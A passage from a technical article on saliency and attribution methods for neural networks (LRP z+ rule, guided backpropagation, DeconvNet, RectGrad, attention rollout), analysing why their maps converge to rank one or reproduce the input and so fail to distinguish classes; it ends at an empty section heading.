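The coefficient also equals one minus the smallest overlap between any two columns, where the overlap is the sum over the rows of the smaller of the two entries. For $B$, the overlap is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which gives 0.3 again. So $\tau(Z)$ is below one exactly when every two columns have a row in which both are positive. Hajnal called such matrices scrambling. A non-negative matrix is scrambling exactly when no two of its columns are orthogonal, so Theorem 1 becomes correct if we also require the columns to sum to one. If the limit is scrambling, the coefficients eventually stay below some number less than one, and their product goes to zero exponentially.

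Conservation also affects how fast the columns align. *Almost Sure Convergence of Products of 2 × 2 Nonnegative Matrices* (2013) describes triangular matrices whose columns align only at a rate of $1/n$. A simple case is the matrix with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The second column of its 16th power is (16, 1), so the second entry is still about 6% of the column's total. If the second column of the original matrix is (0.5, 0.5) instead, so that both columns sum to 1, that share is 0.0015%.

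In a bias-free dense layer, where every neuron is connected to every input, two neurons almost certainly overlap, meaning that at least one input contributes positively to both. If the signs of the weights were independent coin flips, each active input would contribute positively to both neurons with probability 1/4. With 100 active inputs, the chance that none did would be about 3 in 10 trillion. Some neurons may have no positive contributions at all, which makes the rule's denominator zero. This causes no problem in a hidden layer without biases, because such a neuron is inactive and receives no relevance to redistribute.

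Overlap within a single layer isn't necessary either. The matrix with columns (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) has an orthogonal pair of columns and a coefficient of 1. Its square has columns (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which all overlap, and the coefficient for the two layers together is 0.75. The powers of this matrix therefore approach rank one, even though the theorem excludes it. Convolutional layers depend on this kind of indirect overlap across several layers because each neuron draws on only a small patch.

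The bound also depends on the size of the coefficients. Over sixteen layers, a coefficient of 0.3 per layer leaves at most about 4 billionths of the original difference, while a coefficient of 0.95 could leave 44%. Coefficients below one therefore don't guarantee that the difference will be small in a network of fixed depth.

When a conserved chain does converge, its product approaches $c\,\gamma^T$ with $\gamma = (1, \dots, 1)$, because every column of $P_{l+1}$ is an average of the columns of $P_l$, and the region containing the columns shrinks to one point $c$. Multiplying this limit by a starting vector gives $c$ times the sum of the vector's entries. The starting vector contains only the class score, so the map for class $k$ is $f_k(x)\,c$. For a given photograph, every class therefore gets the same picture, scaled by a score that the forward pass had already computed. This also explains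 why Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes flips the sign of a z⁺ map, since the random weights can make the score negative.

### The random walk

The entries of a non-negative matrix whose columns sum to one can be read as the probabilities of a random walk. The walk starts at the output to explain and moves down one layer at a time, going from neuron $j$ to input $i$ with probability $(Z_l)_{ij}$. A pixel's relevance divided by the class score is the probability that the walk ends at that pixel. Excitation Backprop can be interpreted this way, and *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes it as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current position and which stops when it reaches certain positions. The probabilities differ between layers and between photographs.

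Rank one then means that where the walk ends doesn't depend on where it started. Overlap has this effect because it lets two walks, one from "cat" and one from "dog", meet. If the columns of their current neurons overlap by 0.7, we can coordinate their random choices so that both step to the same neuron with probability 0.7, while each still follows its own correct probabilities. Once they have met, they can make identical choices. The chance that they haven't met after $n$ layers is at most the product of the contraction coefficients, and only walks that haven't met can contribute to a difference between the two maps.

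Rules that keep negative contributions don't correspond to a random walk of this kind, because a probability can't be negative.

### Relevance that ends at a bias

So far the layers had no biases. A positive bias also raises a neuron's activation, and in the version of the rule that *Playing the Network Backward* gives, it takes its share:

$$(Z_l)_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\; w_{ji} h_i)}{\max(0, b_j) + \sum_m \max(0,\; w_{jm} h_m)}$$

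A bias absorbs relevance only if it is positive. When $b_j$ is positive, the share it absorbs never reaches the pixels, so column $j$ sums to less than one and the walk may stop at the bias when it reaches neuron $j$.

Sixt and colleagues treat the bias as one more neuron, which restores the column sums but doesn't fix the argument. The enlarged chain may well converge to rank one because nearly all the relevance ends up on the bias neuron. That convergence would not determine the direction of the small remainder that reaches the pixels, which is what the user sees.

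If every neuron in a layer loses the same share to its bias, only the scale of the map changes. Unequal losses are more serious, as the matrix $A$ from the counterexample shows. The matrix $A/3$ is a valid z⁺ matrix whose columns sum to 1/3, 1 and 1. It arises in a network with three neurons per layer. In each layer, the first neuron has weights (1/3, 0, 0) and a bias of 2/3, the second has weights (1/3, 2/3, 0) and no bias, and the third has weights (1/3, 0, 2/3) and no bias. For the input (1, 1, 1), every activation is 1 and each backward matrix is $A/3$.

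The z⁺ maps for the second and third outputs of this network approach the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) and stay 60 degrees apart at any depth. The maps therefore still depend on the output, even though the contributions are all positive and every pair of columns overlaps. However, they become very faint, and with ten layers only 3.5% of the relevance of either output reaches the inputs.

The two walks could meet only at the first neuron, and a walk that steps there is likely to end at a bias soon afterwards. Among walks from the second output that reach the inputs, the share whose first step is to the first position is 1 in 3 with one layer, 1 in 7 with two, 1 in 15 with three, and 1 in 2,047 with ten. The overlap among walks that reach the inputs therefore shrinks too fast for the differences to vanish. The proof of Theorem 1 rescales the columns without accounting for these shrinking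 shares.

Without equal column sums, one needs a measure of distance that ignores scale. Olivier and Thomas use the projective distance, which compares the ratios between the entries of two vectors, and the Birkhoff coefficient, which bounds the fraction of that distance left after multiplying both vectors by a matrix. For $B$ the coefficient is 0.303, close to the 0.3 found earlier. It does not require conservation, but it is below one only if all the entries of the matrix are positive, and a z⁺ matrix has a zero for every negative weight. Olivier and Thomas extend the coefficient to matrices whose positive entries fill a rectangle of rows and columns, which allows for the zeros from inactive neurons but not those from negative weights.

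Two dense layers together usually meet this weaker requirement. An entry of $Z_1 Z_2$ is positive if at least one active neuron between the input and the upper neuron connects them through two positive weights. By the same coin-flip estimate, the chance that none of 100 active neurons does this is about 3 in 10 trillion. As long as the ratios between these entries stay within fixed limits, biases can slow the convergence of a dense chain but cannot stop it. The three-neuron network does not converge to rank one because its second and third positions never exchange relevance, however many layers it has.

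## How quickly and how completely this happens in real networks

VGG-16 has sixteen layers of weights, so the practical question is how close a product of about sixteen matrices gets to rank one. Wide layers make the product approach rank one very quickly, while convolutions and skip connections slow this down.

### Random chains shaped like VGG-16

Sixt and colleagues multiplied chains of random matrices with the shapes of VGG-16's layers, starting from the last layer as the backward pass does. They treated every convolution kernel as 1×1, so a layer of 3×3 kernels between 256 and 128 channels became a 256×128 matrix. After each multiplication, they recorded the median cosine similarity between the columns of the product.

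For non-negative matrices, the gap between this cosine and 1 shrank exponentially. After seven multiplications, all the columns pointed in the same direction, up to floating-point precision. The results were nearly the same whether all the entries were positive or half were zero.

This convergence is much faster than the contraction coefficient guarantees. If the matrix entries are independent Gaussian numbers with the negative ones set to zero, two typical columns, rescaled to sum to one, have a half L1 distance of about 0.71. The coefficient is at least that large, so over seven matrices the bound can't guarantee that less than 9% of an initial difference remains.

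The bound is loose because it assumes the worst case in every layer, in which the whole difference sits on the two neurons with the most different columns. In a wide layer the difference spreads over hundreds of neurons and mostly averages out. One can see this by writing the matrix as a rank-one matrix, whose entries all equal the mean, plus random deviations. When the matrix multiplies a non-negative vector with $n$ entries, the contributions from the mean add up and grow like $n$, whereas those from the deviations partly cancel and grow only like $\sqrt{n}$.

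For these clipped Gaussian matrices, a short calculation shows that each further matrix of width $n$ multiplies the gap between the cosine and 1 by about $2.1/n$. At a width of 512 this factor is 0.004, so six matrices multiply the gap by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The factor is even smaller for VGG-16's widest dense layers, which have 4,096 neurons.

The simulation leaves out the dependence between trained weights. Its chain of single-position kernels also describes how channels mix but not how relevance spreads across the image.

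### Cosine similarity convergence

To measure convergence in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced cosine similarity convergence (CSC). It works as follows:

1. Run the network on an image and keep the activations that the backward rule needs.
2. Pick a layer, replace its relevance with a vector of random Gaussian numbers, and send that vector down to the input with the method's usual rule.
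3. Do the same with a second random vector.
4. At every lower layer, compute the cosine similarity between the two results.

If the product of the matrices between the chosen layer and a lower one is $c\,\gamma^T$, both results are multiples of $c$, so their cosine is 1, or −1 if the multiples have opposite signs. Two unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries would have a cosine near 0. One could instead compare the first two singular values of the product, but this requires building a very large matrix, whereas CSC needs only two backward passes.

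CSC also works for guided backpropagation and other nonlinear rules, where a cosine near 1 still shows that the later layers have lost their influence on the direction.

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images with five random vectors for each, which gave 1,000 paths. They tested a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The median cosine reached at least 0.99 for every method except the z-rule and DeepLIFT. LRP with α = 5 and β = 4, a setting that keeps more negative relevance, converged less strongly on VGG-16.

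The z⁺ rule and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, but still exponentially. Even in the six-layer CIFAR-10 network, the z⁺ rule's median cosine similarity exceeded 0.999999.

A cosine of 0.999999 corresponds to an angle of less than a tenth of a degree, while a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to 8 degrees. At 8 degrees, the component of one vector perpendicular to the other has 14% of that vector's length, so a method that only just reaches 0.99 could still show small differences between classes.

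The cosine similarities at the first convolutional layer are better evidence than those at the pixels. A colour image has only three channels, and vectors with three entries align by chance far more often than vectors with hundreds. Sixt and colleagues give this as the reason for a jump in cosine similarity at the input.

### Swapping the class

CSC uses artificial starting vectors. In a more direct test, Sixt and colleagues computed one map for an image's correct class and another for a randomly chosen class. They measured how similar the two maps were using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

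The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods split into the same two groups on ResNet-50. The second group's scores are not a flaw in themselves for being well above zero, because both maps come from the same photograph and use the same forward activations.

The summed difference between the cat and dog maps in the first section was so small that no pixel can have differed by even a tenth of a grey level in an 8-bit image.

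Common datasets can hide this. Sixt and colleagues point out that each image in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet contains a single object class, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain.

### Convolutions mix channels first and positions later

Each neuron in a convolutional layer has a channel and a position. With a 3×3 kernel, two neurons more than two positions apart share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal and the layer's contraction coefficient is 1. With 1×1 kernels, neurons at different positions share no inputs at any depth, so convergence happens separately at each position.

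Overlapping kernels do spread relevance sideways, but slowly. Consider a ring of $n$ positions with one channel, where each position passes a third of its relevance to itself and a third to each neighbour. Any pattern of relevance on the ring is a sum of waves. A wave that completes $k$ cycles around the ring keeps its shape, and each layer multiplies its height by

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi k/n)}{3}$$

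For $k = 0$ the factor is 1, because total relevance is conserved. The single wave with $k = 1$, which puts more relevance on one side of the ring than the other, disappears most slowly.

| Positions on the ring | Factor per layer | Left after 6 layers | Layers until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.749 | 0.18 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.934 | 0.66 | 68 |
| 28 | 0.983 | 0.90 | 274 |
| 56 | 0.996 | 0.98 | about 1,100 |

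For large $n$, the number of layers needed grows with the square of the width. VGG-16 has three convolutional layers at each of the widths 14, 28 and 56, and two at each of the widths 112 and 224. If relevance spread through these layers as it does on the ring, and pooling left the wave intact, 76% of the single wave would reach the pixels. In this model, VGG-16's convolutional layers can erase the differences between channels but not the difference between the left and right sides of a photograph. Only the dense layers, where every neuron can take input from every position, could erase that difference quickly.

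Sixt and colleagues' tests are consistent with this for a composite form of LRP, which applies the z-rule, which doesn't converge, to the dense layers and the z⁺ rule or a similar one to the convolutions. When they randomised the weights of VGG-16, the maps changed mainly in how strongly each region stood out, while the fine structure within each region stayed the same. The CSC curves showed no convergence in the dense layers, then convergence from the point where the rule switched.

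On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent global convergence. The network has an averaging layer between the last convolutions and the output, and in the backward pass this layer assigns the same gradient vector to every position. The last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7×7 positions, which a few 3×3 kernels can span.

The difference between local and global convergence also affects how to read CSC. In convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues compute the cosine separately at each position, so CSC does not measure how relevance is divided among positions. Suppose one map has relevance $3c$ at the left position and $c$ at the right, and another has $c$ and $3c$. The cosine is 1 at both positions, but the maps highlight opposite sides, and the cosine between the whole maps is 0.6. A CSC near 1 therefore does not by itself show that two classes get the same map. The class-swap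 test compares whole maps, and for the z⁺ rule on VGG-16 it shows that the dense layers remove the coarse differences as well.

### Residual connections

ResNet-50 has sixteen residual blocks. Each block adds its input to the output of a few layers, $h + g(h)$, so relevance can bypass those layers in the backward pass. For the gradient, a block's backward matrix is the identity plus the derivative of $g$. The z⁺ rule divides a neuron's relevance between $h$ and $g(h)$ in proportion to their positive contributions.

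If half of the relevance takes each route, and $Z$ is the matrix of the layers inside the block, the block's matrix is $\tfrac12(I + Z)$. Two columns of the identity are as far apart as two columns can be, so

$$\tau\big(\tfrac12 (I + Z)\big) \;\le\; \tfrac12 \big(1 + \tau(Z)\big)$$

The two-neuron matrix $B$ from the previous section has a coefficient of 0.3. Adding a skip connection that carries half the relevance averages $B$ with the identity, which gives columns (0.85, 0.15) and (0.2, 0.8) and a coefficient of 0.65. After sixteen such blocks, 0.1% of a difference remains, compared with 4 billionths without the skip connections. If the skip connections carried 90% of the relevance, the coefficient would be 0.93 and 31% would remain.

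*Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026), a study of transformers, attributes the slowdown to the number of matrices on each path. Multiplying out $\tfrac12(I+Z_1)\,\tfrac12(I+Z_2)\cdots$ gives one term, or path, for every choice of which blocks to skip. With sixteen blocks, the average path goes through eight matrices, and one path in 65,536 goes through none.

A skip connection can also speed up mixing. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives the example of a matrix that swaps two positions. The matrix alone mixes nothing and has a coefficient of 1. Averaging it with the identity sends half of everything to each position and lowers the coefficient to 0.

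How much a residual network converges depends on how relevance divides at each block, as well as on the architecture. The CSC measurements show that the skip connections in ResNet-50 did not prevent convergence for the converging methods.

### The gradient also drifts towards rank one

Sixt and colleagues say that the gradient does not converge to a rank-one matrix. Their measurements support this for the networks they tested, but some long products of signed matrices do converge to rank one.

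How close a matrix product is to rank one depends on its singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix has rank one when only the largest singular value is above zero, and it is close to rank one when the largest is much larger than the second. *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products* (Hanin and Paouris, 2020) studies products of $N$ independent $n \times n$ matrices whose entries are Gaussian with mean zero. Once $N$ is well above $n \log n$, the largest singular value exceeds the second by a factor of at least $e^{cN/n}$ with high probability, for some constant $c$. The product therefore approaches rank one, but only when its depth $N$ is large compared with its width $n$.

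ReLU masks make little difference to this. In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) proved that in a randomly initialised ReLU network, the singular values of the gradient matrix have the same distribution as if a coin flip had switched each neuron on or off. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) derived the rate at which each singular value of such a masked product grows or shrinks with depth when the weights are Gaussian. Their formula implies that, with half of the neurons active, the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest grows by a factor of roughly $e^{1/n}$ per layer.

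At a width of 512, that ratio would take about 2,400 layers to reach 100. A single clipped Gaussian matrix of the same width, like those in the simulation above, already has a ratio of about 8 because its constant part has rank one and a large singular value. Matrices with mean zero have no constant part, so only chance differences between directions can build up.

These rates apply to random weights, and training could bring the gradient closer to rank one. Haas and colleagues note that a few directions often dominate the gradient matrix in trained networks, and that this dominance can grow during training. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the effect was evidently too weak to remove the influence of the later layers, because the gradient-like z-rule did not converge in the CSC test.

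### Attention rollout in transformers

Chains of non-negative matrices also occur in a popular way of visualising transformers. A transformer represents its input as a list of tokens, such as image patches or words. In each layer, every token takes a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Row $i$ of the attention matrix $A$ contains the weights for token $i$, so its entries are non-negative and sum to one.

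*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which traces information from the input tokens through all the layers. In its usual form it averages each layer's attention heads (parallel attention matrices), mixes the result equally with the identity to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tfrac12\big(I + A_L\big) \cdots \tfrac12\big(I + A_2\big)\, \tfrac12\big(I + A_1\big)$$

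Row $i$ of $R$ is the map for token $i$ at the top of the network. Because the rows sum to one here, the contraction coefficient compares rows instead of columns and is called the Dobrushin coefficient. When it is close to zero, all the top tokens have nearly the same map. Further layers then change little, because they only average rows that are already alike.

This failure is different from class-insensitivity, which rollout has at any depth because its formula does not include the class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout estimates each token's contribution regardless of which class scores highest.

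The bound for residual blocks also applies to rollout. If every attention matrix has a coefficient of 0.2, each mixed matrix has a coefficient of at most 0.6, and the product over twelve layers has a coefficient of at most 0.6¹², or about 0.002.

In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured the coefficient in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers and averaged the rollout over the test set. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the coefficient that rollout would have if the rows within each attention matrix were identical. Each layer would then halve the difference exactly, since only the identity part preserves it.

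| Layers | Measured coefficient | With identical attention rows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The two columns stay within a factor of 1.6 of each other, so the rate of convergence in these models comes almost entirely from the weight of one half that rollout gives to the identity, and very little from what the models learned. The models explained about 69% of the variance in age at every depth, while the coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000.

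The row that all the maps converge to still depends on the weights. Biccari and colleagues found that its L1 distance from a uniform distribution was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models, but only 0.018 in randomly initialised ones.

Rola measured rollout in DINOv2, a family of image transformers trained without labels, on 512 photographs. He compared the coefficient of the averaged rollout with the product of the layers' individual bounds.

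| Model | Layers | Measured coefficient | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S | 12 | 0.093 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2-B | 12 | 0.075 | 0.36 |
| DINOv2-L | 24 | 0.0022 | 0.065 |

Convergence is slower here than in the age models. In DINOv2-B, the attention matrix of a typical photograph has a coefficient between 0.43 and 0.94, depending on the layer, so the 0.2 in the example above is too low for these models. The measured coefficients may also overstate the convergence for a single photograph, because averaging rollouts over many images can only bring the rows closer together on average.

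The bound is five to thirty times too large even though the estimate for each layer is almost always exact. Rola proved that this estimate is exact when, for some pair of tokens with the most different rows, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. This condition held between image patches in all but 10 of 24,576 photograph-layer combinations. The excess therefore comes from multiplying the coefficients and from averaging over photographs. As in the random chains, the coefficient of a product is usually much smaller than the product of the coefficients.

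DINOv2-L's patch features can be used to outline objects and estimate depth pixel by pixel, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. Yet the rollout measure implies that all the patches end up with almost the same representation. Rola attributes the discrepancy to rollout omitting the value projections, the layers between the attention steps, the normalisation, and the learned weights that DINOv2 uses in its skip connections instead of the one half that rollout assumes.

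## Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet: rectified gradients and input recovery

Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also tend to give every class nearly the same map, although their backward passes are not chains of non-negative matrices. Their maps are similar partly because rectified relevance vectors have no negative entries and so resemble each other. When the forward mask also applies, the maps become more similar because the backward pass adds up weight vectors that point partly in the direction of the input.

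### What each rule lets through

All of these methods multiply relevance by the transposed weights, as the gradient does, and differ only at the ReLU. Take a neuron with activation $h_i$ that receives relevance $r_i$ from above:

| Method | Passes $r_i$ on if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $h_i > 0$ |
| DeconvNet | $r_i > 0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $h_i > 0$ and $r_i > 0$ |
| RectGrad | $h_i r_i > \tau$ |

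RectGrad is a stricter version of guided backpropagation. At $\tau = 0$ the two methods have the same ReLU rule, because $h_i r_i$ is positive exactly when both factors are. In practice $\tau$ is a high percentile of these products, so RectGrad keeps only the largest. Sixt and colleagues removed the lowest 98%, and Zheng and colleagues removed the lowest 90%. At the pixels, RectGrad also multiplies the result by the input and sets negative values to zero.

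### Why the theorem for non-negative chains does not apply

Theorem 1 concerns a fixed sequence of non-negative matrices. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet keep the signs of the weights, so a single multiplication can turn a non-negative relevance vector into one with negative entries. Their rectification is also non-linear, so the backward pass is not a single matrix product whose rank could fall.

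The shrinking-cone argument fails for the same reason. Multiplying non-negative relevance by $W_l^T$ gives a vector inside the cone of the layer's weight vectors, but the next rectification can move it outside that cone. In the small network from the first section, changing one row of $W_2$ was enough to give two outputs the rectified maps (2, 4) and (18, −6). Sixt and colleagues therefore treat the failure of these methods as a separate case and refer to the theory of Nie and colleagues.

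### Why the map leans towards the input

Consider a network with one hidden layer and no biases. The guided backpropagation map is a sum over the active neurons:

$$R = \sum_{i:\; w_i \cdot x > 0} \max(0, r_i)\, w_i$$

Its inner product with the input is

$$R \cdot x = \sum_i \max(0, r_i)\, h_i \;\ge\; 0$$

The map's inner product with the input is therefore never negative, for any weights and any explained class. This is also true of deeper bias-free networks, because their last backward step has the same form. Without the rectification, the inner product would equal the class score, which can be negative.

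How closely the map matches the input depends on the weights. Suppose every entry of $w_i$ is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance 1. Split each weight vector into a part along $x$ and a part perpendicular to it. Only the part along $x$ determines whether the neuron is active, so the perpendicular parts of the active neurons still point equally often in opposite directions and average to zero. The parts along $x$ are all positive, which gives

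$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, w \cdot 1(w \cdot x > 0)\,\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

This average counts inactive neurons as zero. Over the active neurons alone it is twice as long, about 0.80.

If the relevance values are non-negative and unrelated to the weights, the relevance-weighted sum of the active weight vectors keeps this direction, because every vector is added. If the relevance values are signed and average to zero, about as many vectors are subtracted as added, and their components along this direction cancel.

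### An example with eight neurons

Let eight hidden neurons have the weights (±2, ±1) and (±1, ±2), which all have the same length. The input (3, 1) activates four of them:

| Weights | Activation | Relevance from output 1 | Relevance from output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 7 | 2 | −3 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The other four neurons have the opposite weights and are inactive. Suppose each of them receives a relevance of 1 from both outputs, which affects only DeconvNet. With a RectGrad threshold of 4, and leaving out its final multiplication by the input, the maps are:

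| Method | Output 1 | Cosine with input | Output 2 | Cosine with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (5, 7) | 0.81 | (−2, −4) | −0.71 |
| Guided backpropagation | (7, 3) | 0.997 | (4, −1) | 0.84 |
| RectGrad | (7, 3) | 0.997 | (3, 1) | 1 |
| DeconvNet | (1, 3) | 0.60 | (−2, −1) | −0.99 |

The two gradients point in almost opposite directions (cosine −0.99) because the two outputs depend on the hidden neurons in conflicting ways. The guided backpropagation maps have a cosine of 0.80 with each other, and both point partly towards the input. DeconvNet also rectifies the backward signal, but it adds the weight vectors of the inactive neurons, which point away from the input.

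### How many neurons it takes

Nie and colleagues proved a version of this for a convolutional layer followed by a dense one. Assuming independent zero-mean Gaussian weights in both layers and a very large number of filters, they showed that guided backpropagation returns approximately the input for every class, while the gradient and DeconvNet without pooling return noise.

They also assumed that all image patches, treated as vectors, have the same length. If the lengths differ, the derivation divides each patch by its length before adding the patches together, so a dim patch contributes as much as a bright one. The recovered picture then resembles the photograph with its local contrast evened out.

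The theorem leaves open how quickly the map approaches the input. For a patch with $p$ values and $N$ filters, the part of the sum along the patch grows like $N$ and the perpendicular error like $\sqrt{N}$. Working out the constants under the same assumptions gives

$$\cos(R, x) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi^2 (p-1)/N}}$$

so what matters is the number of neurons per input value. Nie and colleagues' random convolutional network had 256 filters of size 7×7×3, which gives a cosine of 0.39 for a single patch. Each pixel belongs to about twelve overlapping patches, whose errors partly cancel, so the whole map should be considerably closer to the input than that. Their dense network had 4,096 hidden neurons that each saw all 150,528 input values, for which the formula gives 0.05.

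Their images are consistent with these numbers. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat for the convolutional network and noise for the dense one. Even with 70,000 hidden neurons and the photograph reduced to 64×64 pixels, the dense network's map looked worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. Input recovery therefore depends on local connections as well as on the backward ReLU.

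Adding max-pooling to the random convolutional network made DeconvNet's map recognisable too, because the pooling switches partly replace the missing masks. The switches don't match the masks exactly, since pooling can select an inactive neuron or skip an active one. Nie and colleagues suggest this mismatch might explain the texture-like patterns in DeconvNet's maps.

Their formula for the gradient's noise depends slightly on the image because of an error in the proof, which assigns each inactive neuron the projection of its weight vector instead of zero. With the correct value of zero, the noise has the same mean and covariance for every image. The error doesn't affect the average that the guided backpropagation result relies on. In any particular network, the gradient still differs between images because the masks differ.

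The extension to deep networks has a more serious problem. Nie and colleagues argue that the relevance reaching the first hidden layer is roughly independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, so the one-layer result applies again. Their argument ignores the influence of any single weight on whether its neuron is active. That influence is tiny, but it adds up over many neurons and, in their one-layer theorem, makes the relevance lean towards the input. By the same reasoning, relevance in a hidden layer should lean towards that layer's activations.

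Their conclusion still holds, because such a skew improves input recovery. Guided backpropagation on a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced every fine detail of the photograph.

### What changes in a trained network

Trained weights don't point equally in all directions. Filters in the first layer of an image classifier mostly respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky may activate hardly any of them. A patch that activates none disappears from the map. Nie and colleagues call the set of such patches a "dead zone". Later layers remove more patches, so guided backpropagation in a trained network recovers only part of the image.

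They tested this by giving VGG-16 trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights above it. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more of the background disappeared. Once those layers were trained, it made almost no difference whether the dense layers had trained or random weights.

In another test, they randomised one layer of the trained network at a time. With a random first convolutional layer, the map was blurry. With a random layer in the third block, it was sharp but kept much of the background, and with a random layer in the fifth block, it was sharp and mostly free of background. The trained early layers therefore shape the map, even though the map carries little information about the class.

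Nie and colleagues also explain why the dense layers fail to separate the classes. They plotted histograms of the weights into two neurons of the first dense layer, found that the histograms were very similar, and inferred that all neurons in that layer have nearly the same map. The histograms don't establish this, because shuffling a neuron's weights would leave its histogram unchanged but could change its map completely. The inference also requires the weights to be unrelated to what their inputs represent, so that differences average out over the layer's many inputs. The experiment with random dense layers is better evidence.

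They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed, as expected if these methods recover the input. The gradient changed a lot, but this can't be attributed to the class alone because the attack also changes some of the forward masks.

### Negative filtering as a common rule

Zheng and colleagues extend this account to RectGrad and the z⁺ rule. They define a "negative filtering rule" as a backward rule that deletes some terms from the gradient's step and thereby increases its inner product with the activations of the layer below. Without biases, that inner product for the gradient's step is $\sum_i h_i r_i$, so deleting the terms with negative $r_i$, as guided backpropagation does, increases it. The z⁺ rule deletes negative weights instead, which has the same effect when the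 relevance is non-negative.

RectGrad doesn't always fit the definition, although Zheng and colleagues state that it does. If all four active neurons in the example above receive a relevance of 1, the products $h_i r_i$ are 7, 5, 5 and 1, which sum to 18. A threshold of 4 removes the last product and lowers the sum to 17, but the cosine with the input rises from 0.95 to 0.998 because the deleted weight vector was almost perpendicular to the input. A definition based on the cosine would fit RectGrad better.

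Their first theorem says that with one hidden layer, sufficiently many neurons and independent zero-mean weights, any negative filtering rule gives approximately the input. The weights must be isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely, but they need not be Gaussian. For guided backpropagation, this follows from symmetry. Rotating the weights around the axis through $x$ changes neither their distribution nor which neurons are active, so the average map must lie on that axis. In their experiments, non-Gaussian isotropic weights gave about as much alignment as Gaussian ones.

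The symmetry argument doesn't cover the z⁺ rule, because all-positive weights aren't isotropic. For Gaussian weights and non-negative inputs, the average positive weight at input $i$ over the active neurons is proportional to $1 + x_i/\lVert x \rVert$. With many inputs, this average is nearly the same at every input. The z⁺ map still resembles the input, mainly because the rule multiplies by the input at the end.

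The second theorem, which concerns depth, compares two relevance vectors at a hidden layer, one proportional to the activations and one with independent, identically distributed entries. If the layer's weight vectors are mutually orthogonal and of equal length, the first relevance vector gives a map at least as close to the input as the second does.

When the weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the sum $\sum_i h_i w_i$ over the active neurons is the projection of $x$ onto the span of their weight vectors. Weighting by the activations therefore gives the smallest angle with $x$ of any combination of those vectors. The sum still omits the inactive neurons' share of the input. If that share is half of the squared length of $x$, the cosine between the sum and $x$ is 0.71.

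Zheng and colleagues conclude that relevance becomes more aligned with the activations at each layer on the way down to the pixels, because partial alignment at one layer produces stronger alignment at the layer below.

In a wide layer with Gaussian weights and as many neurons as inputs, rectified random relevance gives a cosine of 0.30 with the input, and relevance proportional to the activations gives 0.58. The second value would be 0.71 if the weight vectors were orthogonal, but random vectors are only approximately orthogonal, and their many small overlaps together lower the cosine.

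No layer can satisfy the conditions of both theorems. The first requires far more neurons than inputs per neuron, while the second requires orthogonal weight vectors, which can't outnumber the inputs. VGG-16's first layer has 64 filters with 27 inputs each, so its weight vectors can't all be orthogonal. Later layers with 512 filters and 4,608 inputs each could satisfy the second theorem, but they have too few filters for the first. A proof for the whole network would need to cover the cases between these two conditions.

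### Alignment in random and trained VGG-16

To test the build-up, Zheng and colleagues applied a modified rule in the top layers of VGG-16 and the ordinary gradient in the rest, then moved the boundary down one layer at a time. On the ImageNet validation set, the cosine similarity between the final map and the input image tended to rise as more layers used the modified rule, whether that was guided backpropagation, RectGrad or the z⁺ rule. Starting the backward pass from a layer's own activations gave a higher cosine similarity than any of the three rules, as the second theorem suggests.

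Alignment was clearly stronger with random weights than with trained ones. The neurons' weight vectors were almost orthogonal to each other and nearly equal in length in the random network, but overlapped more and varied more in length in the trained one.

These departures distort the sum. If several active neurons have similar weight vectors, their common direction is counted several times. Long weight vectors count more than short ones, and any part of the input orthogonal to every active weight vector is lost. In the extreme case where all active weight vectors are multiples of (1, 2), so is the map, for every input that activates them. The map still has a positive inner product with the input, but no longer recovers it.

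In the trained network, the maps showed the edges of a bird but not the leaves and branches around it. Zheng and colleagues started from the activations of different layers and found that colour disappears in the lowest layers and background in the higher ones. They argue that such a map shows which information the network uses for its decision, rather than how important each pixel is. But information that survives the filtering can serve every class, so the map can't show why the network preferred one class to another.

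### Restoring the negative values

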